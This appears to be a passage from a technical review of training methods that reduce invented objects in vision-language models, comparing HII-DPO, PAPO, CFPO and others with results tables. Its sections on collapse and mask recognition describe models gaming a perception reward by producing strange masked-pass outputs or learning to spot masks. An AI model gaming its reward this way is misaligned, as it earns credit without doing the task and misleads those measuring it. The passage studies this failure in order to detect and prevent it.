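HII-DPO trains a model to stop naming an object once it has gone from the picture. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, start from the observation that models expect certain objects in certain scenes, such as a sink in a bathroom or a train on a railway. They look for pictures in which this expectation misleads the particular model they want to train:

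1. An object detector finds an object in a photograph and the system masks it. The two steps repeat until the detector no longer finds the object.
2. The model describes the masked photograph ten times. The system keeps the photograph if at least five descriptions mention the hidden object.
3. The model continues a description of that photograph one sentence at a time. The system pairs a continuation that mentions only visible objects with one that mentions an absent object, after the same preceding words.
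4. Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer the accurate continuation.

Both responses in a pair are about the same masked image, whereas mDPO compares one response across two images. The model must still pay some attention to the picture, because the rejected sentence is the one the scene makes likely.

Yang and colleagues also built a test from about 800 masked photographs that had misled several models. They ask the model being tested whether the hidden object is visible and, separately, ask it for a description. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5 7B's responses that contain an invented object. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also builds its preference pairs sentence by sentence. "Random object masks" is HII-DPO without step 2.

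| Training | Ordinary photos (Object HalBench) | Ordinary photos (AMBER) | Masked photos, yes or no | Masked photos, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| mDPO | 30.7 | 27.5 | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 14.6 | 38.3 | 38.8 |
| Random object masks | 9.3 | 15.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| HII-DPO | 4.0 | 13.5 | 28.1 | 18.8 |

On ordinary photographs, HII-DPO is only slightly ahead of SENTINEL. Its rate on Object HalBench is 4.0%, against 5.5% for SENTINEL, a difference of four or five descriptions if the benchmark had 300 photographs here, as it did in the tests of mDPO. HII-DPO's lead is much larger on masked photographs, which come from the same process as its training data. Choosing training pictures that mislead the model clearly helps on masked photographs, since the rate is twice as high when the training pictures have random objects masked.

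The comparison does not include coverage, so HII-DPO may have invented fewer objects partly because it named fewer objects overall. Scores on general tests changed little. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 78.5% to 77.8%, while the score on MM-Vet, a broader test, rose from 31.0 to 33.8.

The method also worked on newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the rate of inventions in descriptions of masked photographs fell from 47.0% to 17.4%. That model was already wrong on the yes-or-no question only 3.6% of the time, so it could often tell that an object was missing and still name it in a longer description.

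### Strange outputs that earn the reward

A model rewarded for the difference between its outputs with the full image and with the masked image can increase that difference by making the masked-image output strange, without using the full image any better. The divergence has no upper limit, so this can earn more reward than answering correctly.

When Wang, Guo and colleagues set g to 0.02 and left out the entropy terms, PAPO's 7-billion-parameter model began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. A judge model rated its responses about 18% less relevant to the question than the GRPO model's, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. With g at 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy collapsed to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without the perception reward.

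During the collapse, the accuracy reward falls, the entropy of both passes rises, and more updates reach GRPO's size limit, so it can be detected from the training logs before anyone reads the responses. Collapse is more likely with larger models and when every image patch is masked.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tried four remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding an entropy term for just the masked pass delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A stronger drift penalty prevented it and gave an average accuracy of 60.4%. An entropy term for the full pass gave 61.1%, and entropy terms for both passes gave 61.7%.

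When both entropy terms were too weak, the model still collapsed late in training. Yet it averaged 59.4%, above plain GRPO, and scored higher on counting (92.5%) than the versions that stayed stable. A good benchmark score therefore does not rule out this collapse.

The published formula may be another clue. Both PAPO and CFPO estimate the divergence for each word as r − log r − 1, where r is the word's probability in the full pass divided by its probability in the masked pass. The standard estimator uses the inverse ratio. For a word that is 1,000 times as likely with the full image, the printed formula gives 992 and the standard one gives 5.9. The difference may only be a notation error, but if the software follows the printed formula, a few words with very high ratios could supply most of the reward.

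### Learning to recognise the mask

A model may also learn what a mask looks like. If it is trained to be less confident only on images with black patches, it can meet that objective by becoming cautious whenever it sees them. It would then do no better on an unmasked photograph of a kitchen without a sink.

PAPO's results with a black image fit this concern. Training with a black image improved average accuracy over GRPO by only 1.4%, compared with up to 4.4% for partial masks. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that a black image encourages the model to attend to the picture regardless of what it shows. The model can earn the reward just by detecting whether a picture is present.

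In one of HII-DPO's sample descriptions, the trained model apparently takes the masked area for part of the scene. It describes a tree trunk against a black background that "creates a striking contrast", while the untrained model describes a park with a bench and a person. Yang and colleagues list recognising masked regions as one way training could reduce invented details. The large improvement on ordinary photographs shows that the model learned more than how to recognise masks.

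There is little evidence on whether training with one kind of mask helps with another. The best comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested mDPO, a method that trains on cropped images, on images with masked objects. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, mDPO reduced inventions in descriptions from 68.6% to 53.2% but barely changed the yes-or-no answers. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it reduced inventions in descriptions from 67.9% to 48.3% and yes-or-no errors from 69.5% to 45.6%. Some of the benefit carries over, but SENTINEL, which does not train on masked images, did better than mDPO in three of these four comparisons.

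A more direct test would be to train the generator on one kind of mask and compare results on black squares, blurred areas, wrong pictures and edits that fill the gap with realistic background. None of these papers does this. Training on several kinds of mask might also help, since no single visual sign would identify them all.

### Losing knowledge that was correct

Training against the prior can remove useful parts of it. With CSS added to training on VQA v2, Learned-Mixin's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 77.9% to 73.3%. Its accuracy on open questions did not change.

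Yang and colleagues explain how this can happen with losses like mDPO's. If a description of a kitchen mentions a stove, a window and a sink, and the mask hides only the sink, the image loss lowers the probability of the whole description given the masked image, including the accurate remarks about the stove and window. The model may learn to write short, cautious descriptions and to stop using background knowledge that helps it interpret unclear parts of a picture.

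To test this, they added their masked photographs to SENTINEL's training as rejected images. The rate of inventions fell from 5.5% to 1.5% on Object HalBench and from 38.8% to 8.6% in descriptions of the masked photographs. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on VQA v2 and 1.3 on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, which are small drops compared with the reduction in inventions. In the same comparison, mDPO was eleven points less accurate than the untrained model at reading text in pictures, but it also used different training data, so the image loss may not be responsible.

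HII-DPO limits the damage by comparing single sentences that follow identical text, so the training does not penalise accurate sentences elsewhere in the description. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 12.5% with preference pairs made from whole descriptions and 4.0% with pairs made from single sentences. For text, Li and colleagues protect the model's existing knowledge by using its own earlier answers as training targets when the passage is irrelevant.

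PAPO seems to do little harm of this kind. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the models on general-knowledge questions, each paired with an image of random noise, which should lower the accuracy of a model that has learned to depend on every image. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.7% when trained with PAPO and 39.3% with GRPO, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% with GRPO.

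### Trusting a false source

A model trained to answer "The Rolling Stones" has learned to repeat a false statement because a passage contains it. Li and colleagues intend this, so that users can correct outdated knowledge by supplying a new passage, without retraining the model. But the model receives no sign of whether a passage is a correction, an error or a deliberate falsehood.

A conflict test cannot detect the failure because it counts the swapped answer as a success. Researchers can detect it only by also testing the model on sources known to be wrong and scoring the answers for truth.

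Li and colleagues leave untrustworthy sources to later work. They suggest ranking some sources above the model's own knowledge and others below it. Training could then pair the same altered passage with different answers, depending on a label for the passage's source. The system would still need accurate labels, and the best policy would still depend on how often the sources are right, a difficulty that Pham and Tran describe.

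### Cost and control compared with subtraction

Training adds computation at the start, but the finished model writes at its normal speed, whereas subtraction adds computation to every response. PAPO's masked pass made each training step 19% slower for the 3-billion-parameter model and 42% slower for the 7-billion-parameter one. CFPO's steps took about 50% longer, partly because it changes the model's attention, which rules out the fastest software for computing it. Training would therefore usually require less total computation for a service that answers millions of questions, while subtraction would require less for a few hundred documents.

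The two approaches have rarely been compared fairly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues list results on LLaVA-1.5 in which visual contrastive decoding reduced CHAIR-S from 53.6 to 48.8 and mDPO reduced it from 54.7 to 35.7. The first pair of figures comes from another team's tests, so only the large difference between the reductions is informative.

Subtraction is easier to adjust than training, because an operator can raise the contrast strength for summaries, lower it for general questions, or set it to zero to recover the original model. After training, the balance between source and prior is in the weights, so changing it requires retraining or keeping several versions of the model. Labels such as "from context" restore a little control if they are accurate, because a program can reject answers that are not labeled as coming from the passage.

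Training also affects later measurements of the prior. PAPO and CFPO train the masked pass to differ from the full pass, so its output no longer reflects only the language prior. Such a model will score well on tests of how much masking changes its output because it was trained on nearly the same measure. Conflict tests, human checks of the finished text, and scorers that have not had the same training avoid this problem. Subtracting the model's masked pass during generation could also overcorrect.
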